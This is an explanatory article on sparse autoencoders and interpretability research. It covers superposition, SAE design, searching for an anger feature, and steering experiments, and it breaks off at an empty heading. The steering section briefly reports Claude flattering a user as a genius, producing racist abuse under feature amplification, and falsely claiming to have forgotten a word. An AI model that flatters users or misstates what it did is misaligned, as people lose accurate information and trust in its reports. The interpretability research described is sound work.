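# Sparse autoencoder features and the search for concepts such as anger in language models

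## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers that the language model holds at one point in its processing and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Brexit or keyboard shortcuts, and researchers would like to know whether others correspond to anger or sadness. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations.

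Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well. Whatever the model learns about anger is somewhere in those numbers, without a label. An SAE gives researchers a list of candidate concepts, but they disagree about what the candidates are. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential SAE paper from the AI company Anthropic, left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". Critics have since suggested that the SAE training method itself may create some of the features it appears to find.

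### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream:

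residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the residual stream at any layer equals the token's original list of numbers plus everything the blocks have added so far. Earlier layers can affect later ones only through this total, so it is a natural place to look for concepts.

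An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is also an arrow in that space, usually of length 1. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far an activation points along a direction. A model represents a concept linearly if moving along one direction means more of that concept. In this picture, an activation is a sum of concept directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". SAEs start from this picture, though it fits some concepts better than others.

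### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP block computes on the way to its output. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, so a concept can be hard to find by looking at single neurons. Researchers call these mixed neurons polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send) and Korean text, so its activation alone could not show which of these was present. A neuron in Inception v1, an older image model, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

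The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A 4,096-dimensional space can fit only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours represented in only two dimensions. The three colour directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. Pure red of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along the red direction and −½ along green and blue. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves red. But if red and green are both present at strength 1, each gives a reading of 1 − ½ = ½, which is too low. This error is called interference, and the scheme works only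 if the colours rarely occur together. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that most concepts are absent most of the time. That seems a fair assumption about language, since few sentences are about both Korean grammar and web traffic.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks learn such arrangements, with features in pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They were cautious about how much of this applies to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two features share a single dimension, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

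Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that a model whose directions are all at right angles can still have polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause. Imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.7. Training to reduce loss therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. This argument and failed experiments persuaded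 the team that building a language model with very sparse neurons would not make the neurons interpretable, so they turned to decomposing activations after training. Researchers still dispute how well superposition describes large models.

### From sparse coding to language models

If the hypothesis is roughly right, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the task is to recover that set. Other fields had worked on this task long before. From the early 1960s, some neuroscientists proposed that the brain represents information with few signals active at a time. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sparse combinations of basic patterns, which matched the behaviour of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues trace the method back to this work. Meanwhile, signal-processing researchers studied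 how to rebuild a signal from a few elements of an overcomplete dictionary, which has more elements than the signal has dimensions.

The classical methods run a separate search for every signal, which is too slow for the billions of activations a language model produces. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a powerful search might recover features the model itself cannot use. The exact search problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it quickly in general, and a language model certainly does not solve it while processing text. An SAE replaces the search with one multiplication and a simple cut-off, similar to the computation in an MLP block, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model itself.

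Several researchers took up SAEs after *Toy Models of Superposition*, first in interim reports and then in a 2023 manuscript by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues on small language models. The paper by Bricken and colleagues followed that October. They collected 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons and used them to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. By mid-2024, Anthropic had dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had one of 16 million for GPT-4.

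### The parts of an SAE

An activation x consists of n numbers, and the SAE's dictionary size M is usually much larger than n. The SAE processes x in three steps and is then scored.

The first step is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E with one row per feature and adds a list of offsets b, which gives one number per feature, the pre-activation:

a = Ex + b

The second step applies an activation function σ, which sets most of these numbers to zero and lets none be negative:

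f = σ(a)

The result f is a list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. Third comes the decoder, which multiplies f by a matrix D and adds an offset c to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation:

x̂ = Df + c = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of D, one direction per feature, and together they form the dictionary. The training score, or loss, has two parts:

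loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S(f) grows with the amount of activity in f and the number λ sets how heavily that activity is penalized. Using more features generally reduces the reconstruction error but increases the penalty. Some designs replace the penalty with a hard limit.

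Researchers train the SAE by running a large body of text through the language model, which they leave unchanged, and adjusting E, D, b and c by gradient descent to lower the loss. This training uses no labels, so the dictionary gains a direction for anger only if that direction helps rebuild activations with few active features. The standard loss also does not measure how a direction affects the model's output, so that effect can later serve as an independent check on a feature.

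Researchers usually fix the length of each direction dᵢ at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce a penalty on activation values by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions, without making the activations any sparser. Some features also stop firing during training. Barez and colleagues put the share of these dead features at 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. Researchers revive them by resetting their weights or adding a term to the loss.

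The word "feature" can refer to an activation value or a direction. The activation value fᵢ is a single number that changes from token to token and measures how strongly the feature fires. The direction dᵢ is a list of n numbers that stays fixed after training and gives what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an "encoder view" of a feature, which looks at the inputs that activate it, from a "decoder view", which looks at its direction. The two views can differ because the encoder row and the decoder column are separate sets of numbers. In many SAEs they start out equal but can diverge during training. So a feature could fire on angry text and yet have a direction that represents something besides anger. Some papers, including *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), call the SAE's units "latents" and keep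 "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to hold.

### A worked example

Suppose the activation has three numbers, x = (3.2, 3.6, 2.0), and the dictionary has four directions of length 1. To simplify the arithmetic, the encoder rows equal the directions, the offsets are zero, and the encoder uses a plain ReLU. The labels are invented.

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | Activation value | Contribution |
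|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "anger" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.8 | 4.8 | (2.88, 3.84, 0) |
| 2, "speaking to someone" | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0, 0, 2.0) |
| 3, "gratitude" | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4, "cooking" | (0, −1, 0) | −3.6 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The first pre-activation is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.6 + 0 × 2.0 = 4.8, and the others follow in the same way. The ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, which leaves two active features. Adding their contributions gives

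x̂ = (2.88, 3.84, 0) + (0, 0, 2.0) = (2.88, 3.84, 2.0)

The difference x − x̂ is (0.32, −0.24, 0), and the squared error is 0.1024 + 0.0576 + 0 = 0.16. Apart from this small error, the SAE has replaced three numbers that mean nothing to a reader with "anger at 4.8, speaking to someone at 2.0". This hardly simplifies an activation with three dimensions, but it does simplify one with 4,096 dimensions when only 50 features are active.

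### Four ways to enforce sparsity

A ReLU alone does not guarantee that only a few features fire. The four common SAE designs differ mainly in what they add to the ReLU.

The 2023 papers used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all activation values to the loss, so training pushes weak values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so tokens keep k values on average, but individual tokens may keep more or fewer. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θᵢ, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged, while a penalty on the number of active features pushes the thresholds up.

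The L1 penalty has a known side effect called shrinkage, in which the SAE lowers its total loss by understating how strongly each feature is present. In the worked example, with λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.16 + 0.1 × (4.8 + 2.0) = 0.84. If both values shrink by 0.05, to 4.75 and 1.95, the squared error rises to 0.165 but the penalty falls to 0.67, so the total drops to 0.835. The newer designs avoid shrinkage because they restrict only whether a value is nonzero, not how large it is. However, they can drop a weaker feature entirely. With TopK and k = 1, the example would keep "anger" and drop "speaking to someone", and the squared error would jump from 0.16 to 4.16. A JumpReLU threshold of 2.5 on the second feature would do the same.

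BatchTopK lets the number of features vary from token to token, instead of fixing it at k. Bussmann and colleagues found that their SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others, which suggests that activations differ in how much they contain. In their tests, BatchTopK rebuilt activations better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma were mixed. After training, they switch to a single fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

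It is less clear that the design affects which concepts turn up. He et al. had a language model rate 768 randomly chosen features from TopK and L1 dictionaries for how clear a pattern each showed, and found no significant difference between the two types. The directions in the two types of dictionary were also far more similar than expected by chance.

### Dictionary size and sparsity budget

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder must choose the dictionary size, or width, and the sparsity budget, which is the average number of features active at once (written L0). With TopK and BatchTopK, the trainer sets this budget directly, while with L1 or JumpReLU, the trainer usually adjusts λ until the average is close to the target.

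Few research groups make these choices for themselves, because training SAEs takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than 20 per cent of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 to produce Gemma Scope, a public collection of over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features. Most of these SAEs come in versions with different sparsity budgets. According to the model card for Google's *gemma scope*, the SAE in the public demonstration has about 16,000 features and an average L0 of 71. Zhengfu He and colleagues released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B in the same year as Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to Google's collection, which covers the Gemma 3 models.

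| Release | Language models | Dictionary sizes | Sparsity budget (L0) | Design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, three sizes | about 16,000 to 1 million | several; 71 in the demonstration | JumpReLU | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | about 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 | TopK, with a threshold after training | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes | about 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU | McDougall and colleagues |

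In the larger Llama Scope dictionaries, 50 of about 131,000 features are active at once, or roughly one in 2,600. The smaller dictionaries have a quarter as many features but the same number active, so their average feature fires four times as often. A feature that fires more often is probably broader. Dictionary size and the number of active features therefore affect whether a dictionary has one feature for anger, several for different kinds of anger, or one that blends anger with something else. Because many studies use the same few public collections, the choices of the few people who trained them affect a large share of the published findings.

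### Looking for an anger feature

A dictionary arrives as a numbered list with no names, so someone who wants the anger feature has to search for it. There is no single standard procedure. A typical one starts with two sets of text, one angry and one neutral, matched as closely as possible in topic and length. The researcher runs both through the language model, passes the activations at the chosen layer through the SAE, and records how strongly each feature fires on each token. Since a text has many tokens and a feature may fire on only a few, the researcher takes either the average or the maximum over the text. Each feature i then gets a score:

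scoreᵢ = average of fᵢ on angry texts − average of fᵢ on neutral texts

The features with the highest scores are the candidates, but this ranking is crude. Suppose one feature averages 6.0 on angry text and 4.5 on neutral text, while another averages 1.2 and 0. The first has the larger difference, but it fires on nearly everything, and the second looks much more like a feature for anger. A high score can also reflect exclamation marks, swearing or addressing someone as "you", which are all more common in angry writing, and matching the texts by topic doesn't remove these differences. Researchers therefore use other measures too. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) lists activation frequency, selectivity and magnitude among the usual ways of ranking features.

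Next, the researcher reads the passages from a large body of text on which each candidate feature fires most strongly, and checks whether they have anger in common. Nobody can do this for a hundred thousand features, so a language model usually writes a short label for each. He et al. sent GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a description. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used the top 16, drawn from 1.7 million sentences, to label all 36,864 features of one SAE. Researchers can then search the labels for "anger" and related words without preparing any texts. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone browse features from the Google and Llama collections. These searches depend on the quality of the labels, and a label based on the strongest activations may not fit passages where the feature fires more weakly.

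Reading shows when a feature fires, but the researcher has to intervene to find out what it does. Ablation sets the feature to zero. In the worked example, this means subtracting the contribution of "anger", (2.88, 3.84, 0), from the activation, which leaves (0.32, −0.24, 2.0). Steering adds the feature's direction to the activation. Adding three units of "anger" turns (3.2, 3.6, 2.0) into (5.0, 6.0, 2.0). In both cases, the language model continues from the altered activation, and the researcher compares its output with what it writes without the change. If the label is right, ablation should make an angry continuation less likely, and steering should add anger to a neutral one.

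One of Bricken and colleagues' conditions for a useful decomposition is that a feature's effects on later layers should be consistent with the account of when it fires. A feature can fail this test because the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, which doesn't ensure that a feature that fires on angry text will also make the model write angry text.

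## The view that features are the model's own concepts

Researchers who see SAE features as the model's own concepts are making a strong claim, because an SAE could sort activations into neat categories that play no part in how the model works. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "conceptual interpretability" for the attempt to understand the concepts an AI system is using. For an anger feature to be such a concept, the model would have to use it, so that changing the feature changes the output in a way that fits the label. The feature would also have to be a real component of the activation, rather than the product of one of many equally good ways of dividing it up. Anthropic's experiments in 2023 and 2024 mainly provide evidence that models use the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg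 and Garg, 2026) gives the best argument that the division isn't arbitrary.

### The hope of a basic set

Before SAEs, researchers had found many directions in neural networks with recognisable meanings. Bricken and colleagues thought it natural to suppose that more complex directions can be built from a "basic set" of such directions. They conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary would return a less specific version of that set. Some of their results supported this view.

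Their most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98 per cent of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron did anything similar. When the team ablated the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They then trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start, and trained a separate SAE on it. This SAE had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

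One worry was that the features might reflect only patterns in the text, not anything about the model. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the language model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's features each fired on a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest. Training had evidently given the original model's activations a structure that did not come from the text alone.

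Arabic script is an easy case because a computer can recognise it from its characters. Anger has no such marker, and a one-layer model may not represent it in any depth.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended this work to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead.

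Many of the live features responded to a meaning rather than to a particular string of characters. The best known fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation every time. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Another feature fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Because it also fired on division by zero, the team concluded that it represented errors in code.

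The team tested such labels on four features, chosen because they were simple to interpret. It had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each feature. When a feature fired strongly, the text nearly always matched. Weaker activations matched less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present.

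Templeton and colleagues also list several features connected with emotion:

| Feature | What it fires on |
|---|---|
| Sadness | crying, grief and other expressions of sorrow |
| Wish to be alone | people asking for time or space to themselves |
| Inner conflict | dilemmas and divided feelings |
| Empathy | people relating to someone else's experience |
| Unease | a sudden sense that something is wrong |
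| "I'm fine" | cheerful but insincere answers to "how are you?" |

The paper names no feature for anger. The closest are features for hatred, threats and insults, which it lists among features that may matter for safety. But it describes only a tiny selection from millions of features, so the dictionaries may well contain anger features that it does not mention.

The evidence that the model uses a feature is strongest for sadness. The team gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They then ablated each active feature in turn and measured how far the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" fell. The two features with the largest effects were one for the wish to be alone, which fired from the word "alone" onwards, and the sadness feature, which fired on "John feels". The prompt contained no word for sadness, so the model had apparently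 inferred John's mood and used it to choose the next word. Looking only at the most active features would not have shown this, because across this prompt and one about basketball, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12.

This is still a single sentence, and it doesn't show that the model was sad, or even that it believed John was sad. As Chalmers points out, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of active features leaves out how the concepts fit together and what attitude the system takes to them.

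### Steering Claude

The most famous results came from steering. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error left over. At every token, they fixed one feature in the reconstruction at a chosen value and left the error unchanged. They expressed the chosen value as a multiple of the feature's highest value on the SAE's training data.

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to 10 times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. With a feature for sycophantic praise at 5 times its maximum, it called a user a genius for inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The inner conflict feature had a more useful effect. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so, although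 a model of this kind cannot forget a word on request. With the feature at twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

Some effects were too precise to come from a change of topic. One feature fired on functions that add numbers, even if only by calling another function. The team turned it up while Claude was reading a function that multiplies, and asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. Turning up the code error feature made the model invent an error message for correct code, and turning it far down made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. The researchers had labeled these features based on the texts where they fired, and the labels correctly predicted what happened when the team turned the features up in texts where they normally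 would not fire.

These results are good evidence that the model can use the directions. They are weaker evidence about what it normally does with them, because the team usually had to set features to values beyond any they had observed. The researchers suspected they had to do this because related features are normally active together and they were changing only one. When they set a feature to 100 times its observed maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense.

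They also compared seven features with contrast directions. They computed each direction by taking the average activation on one or two examples with a concept and subtracting the average on one or two without it. Both methods worked in two cases, and only the feature worked in the other five. The team acknowledged that more examples might have made the contrast directions just as good.

Steering cannot show that a feature is a basic unit, because a direction that blends anger with disgust would probably also make a model write angrier text. Templeton and colleagues said they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations, and that the theory behind those features was still not well tested.

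### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from the idea that activations are sums of concept directions and turn it into a precise assumption, or postulate:

f(x) = Az(x)

In this formula x is a text and f(x) is the list of d numbers the model produces for it. The matrix A has M columns, each a direction of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of the M concepts in the text. None of these strengths is negative, and at most K are above zero. The formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it describes what is supposed to be in the model before anyone trains an SAE, and it has no error term. Peng and colleagues call the directions and their strengths atomic.

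They also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. In symbols, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This ensures that only one combination of at most K directions can produce a given activation. If two different lists, each with at most K nonzero entries, gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and A would map it to zero, which the condition rules out.

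The theory also requires a property called richness. For every set of K atoms, there must be texts that contain exactly those atoms, and their strengths must vary freely. For K = 2, we can plot the texts that contain only anger and disgust, with the strength of anger on one axis and of disgust on the other. If anger were always exactly twice as strong as disgust, every point would lie on one line through the origin, and a single direction could represent both. Richness means that no finite number of such lines covers all the points. For larger K, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the lines. This is an idealisation, because a real model accepts only finitely many texts, and finitely many lines can always cover finitely many points.

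### Why a smaller exact dictionary costs twice as much

Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with any other dictionary that meets the same technical conditions and reproduces every activation exactly. If the atoms are rich, every such dictionary must use at least K active features on some text. One with fewer than M features in total must use at least 2K on some text. One with the same M and K as the atomic dictionary must have the same entries, though their order may differ. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries with redundant entries.

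Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might call the whole scene a "sidewalktree", which saves a dictionary entry and shortens the daily description. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker needs a second word, "nosidewalk", and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is then back to two words, and a lone tree takes two words to describe instead of one. If t is the direction for tree and s is the direction for sidewalk, the new words are t + s and −s. Adding them gives t, but no sum with positive strengths gives s, so a lone sidewalk would need yet another word.

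The proof is easiest to see when K = 1, so that each text contains a single atom. No two atoms point the same way, so if another dictionary also uses one feature per text, each of its features can stand for only one atom. It therefore needs at least M features. A smaller dictionary must use two or more features to describe some atom.

For larger K, Peng and colleagues draw a line between each atom and every rival feature that helps to build it. Any group of up to 2K atoms spans as many dimensions as it has members, so at least that many rival features must connect to it. If this holds for groups of every size, Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about pairing, guarantees that each atom can be paired with a different rival feature. They show that it does hold if the rival always uses fewer than 2K features at once, so such a rival must have at least M features. They also checked their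 theoretical results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

### Why common atoms come first

Real dictionaries are not exact and may be far smaller than the full set of atoms. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers a dictionary of m features, where m is smaller than M, whose reconstruction error on some body of text is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The dictionary must have the same sparsity limit K as the atoms.

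Let pᵢ be the share of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. To recover an atom means to have a feature that points in nearly the same direction and one that fires on nearly the same texts. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. If anger is an atom and a common one, even a fairly small dictionary should contain it.

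The proof starts with a dictionary limited to the m most common atoms. It makes errors only on texts that contain other atoms, which make up at most a fraction T(m) of all texts. Any dictionary close to the best must therefore also have a small total error, so it cannot do badly on a combination of atoms that occurs often.

The next step in the argument is to show that the dictionary must closely match the plane for each common combination of concepts. Activations from angry texts about taxation, for example, fill part of a plane. A dictionary might use different pairs of features for different parts of that plane, but nearby activations need similar sets of features, so a single pair must cover a sizeable region. That pair must span almost the same plane as the activations. Angry texts about football give a second plane. The two planes meet in a single line, the direction for anger, and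 the dictionary can match both planes only if it has a feature close to that line.

The guarantee can be weak. If the share of texts containing the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the √(m/C) most common atoms. A dictionary 100 times larger therefore extends the guarantee to only ten times as many atoms. If the shares fall as 1/i, a pattern known as Zipf's law, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of atoms. Templeton and colleagues tentatively linked Zipf's law to the way their features depended on how common a concept was. In simulations, though, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

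### What the theory takes for granted

Neither theorem shows that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. In response, they tested the postulate's consequences with SAEs of different sizes and on different data, and the results were largely favourable. But they used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and left the residual stream for later work.

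The postulate also requires activations to be exact sparse linear sums of atoms. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. Some of this could come from atoms too rare for the dictionaries to include, but some might be structure that no sparse sum of directions can capture. The theory also describes only how activations are built, so a proof that anger is an atom would still leave open whether later layers use it. Evidence that they do has to come from experiments such as ablation and steering.

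Theorem 2 also assumes that when one atom is present, any other atom is absent with at least some fixed, nonzero probability ρ. This seems reasonable for anger and disgust. A driver stuck in traffic is angry but not disgusted, and someone who finds mould in the fridge may be disgusted but not angry. The two appear together in other texts, such as a complaint about a dirty restaurant.

Whether an SAE learns separate features for anger and disgust depends partly on how often one occurs without the other. Suppose their directions are at right angles, and nine out of ten angry texts contain both at strength 1, while the tenth contains only anger, also at strength 1. A single feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the nine perfectly and leaves a squared error of ½ in the tenth, an average of 0.05 per angry text. Separate features would remove this error but take up another place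 in the dictionary. If leaving out some other concept adds a squared error of 1 each time it occurs, using the place for that concept reduces the total error more, as long as it appears more than one-twentieth as often as anger. A small dictionary may therefore blend anger with disgust even if the model keeps them apart, and an SAE trained only on restaurant complaints would gain little from separating them at any size. This is consistent with the theorem, since C can depend on ρ.

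Anger and rage are a harder case, because every text that expresses rage also expresses anger. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for nested concepts like these. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary will have features that fire on the right texts, but not that those features will have the right directions, which steering uses.

Even if the theory is right, anger might not be one of the atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) describes a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes but skips some of them. Other features cover the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". Most people would count apostrophes as one concept, but the SAE has several features for them. Similarly, a model might have separate atoms for outrage at injustice and irritation at delays, but none for anger in general.

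## The view that features are useful descriptions without being basic units

An anger feature could be useful even if the model has no single unit for anger. Someone sorting customer complaints needs a category that picks out the angry letters, but doesn't need to settle whether anger is one emotion or several. On this view, a feature is useful if it helps researchers find something true that they can confirm in another way. A feature that blends two concepts, or covers only part of one, may still do that. So the view can be right even though researchers have split features into smaller parts in experiments.

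This view is also compatible with the theory of atomic features. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, who worked on that theory, also co-wrote *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which defends SAEs on practical grounds.

### Known and unknown concepts

The defence responds to disappointing results. Two large evaluations in 2025 found that simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting a given concept in text, and one of them found the same for steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that in all these tests the researcher names the concept at the start. In other work the researcher is looking for the concept, for example to find out what makes people click on a headline. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept itself is ordinary. Surprise is a familiar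 concept, for instance, but few people could say whether it predicts clicks.

People who hold this view give a simple reason why SAEs do badly on known concepts. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features cannot contain any information about anger that the activation lacks, and the imperfect reconstruction suggests that they lose some. A classifier that works directly on the activation has more information to use. Prompting is a strong alternative to steering because companies train their models to follow instructions, so asking for an angry reply usually works. But a researcher who doesn't know what to look for has neither the labelled examples a classifier needs nor a topic for a prompt. An SAE provides a list of candidates that is long enough to include unexpected concepts and short enough for a computer to check one by one.

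Discovery can also tolerate unreliable features. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines are angry, and that angry headlines get 30 clicks on average while the others get 20. A feature fires on 120 of the angry headlines, chosen more or less at random, and on none of the others. As a detector it is poor, because it misses 40 per cent of the angry headlines. But the headlines on which it fires average 30 clicks, and the rest average

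(80 × 30 + 800 × 20) / 880 ≈ 20.9

The difference is 9.1 clicks, close to the true 10, so the feature still stands out as a predictor. The researcher can then have people or a language model label all 1,000 headlines for anger and measure the effect again without the SAE. If the feature responds to exclamation marks rather than anger, the new labels will probably reveal the mistake.

This second step catches false leads but not concepts the search missed. If the dictionary has no feature for sarcasm, the search will not find sarcasm, and no later step will reveal the gap. An SAE can therefore give much stronger evidence that a concept matters than that no other concept does.

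### Headlines, rhymes and sums

Peng, Movva and colleagues base their argument mainly on two studies. In the first, Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that predict an outcome, such as engagement with news headlines or a congressional speaker's party. They trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, which included asking a language model for ideas and counting short phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

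This work provides good evidence that SAE features make useful categories for text. It provides little evidence about how a language model works internally, because its aim was to learn about readers and politicians.

The second study, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), did concern a model's own workings. They used a close relative of the SAE to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Once the first line was complete, features for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. Interventions on the model supported this. The team also found two features that together gave 95 when the model added 36 and 59. One was for a final digit of 5, and the other was for adding a number near 40 to one near 50, which few people would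 have thought to build a classifier for.

The rabbit example also shows that a feature's usefulness can depend on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that a feature that fired on all animals could not have shown whether the model was planning its rhyme. Dictionary size therefore still matters to someone who treats features merely as useful descriptions.

Researchers have reported several smaller successes with SAEs. One group used them to compare two versions of a model and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings in historical texts. Another used them to study the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

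The argument has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. The most important problems may involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic. Some newer studies have also had better results with SAEs on known concepts, so the division between known and unknown concepts is only a tendency. The argument also relies on sorting results that were already published. A stronger test would compare SAEs with other discovery methods on the same problems, as the headline study did.

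### Panic and frustration in Claude Opus 4.6

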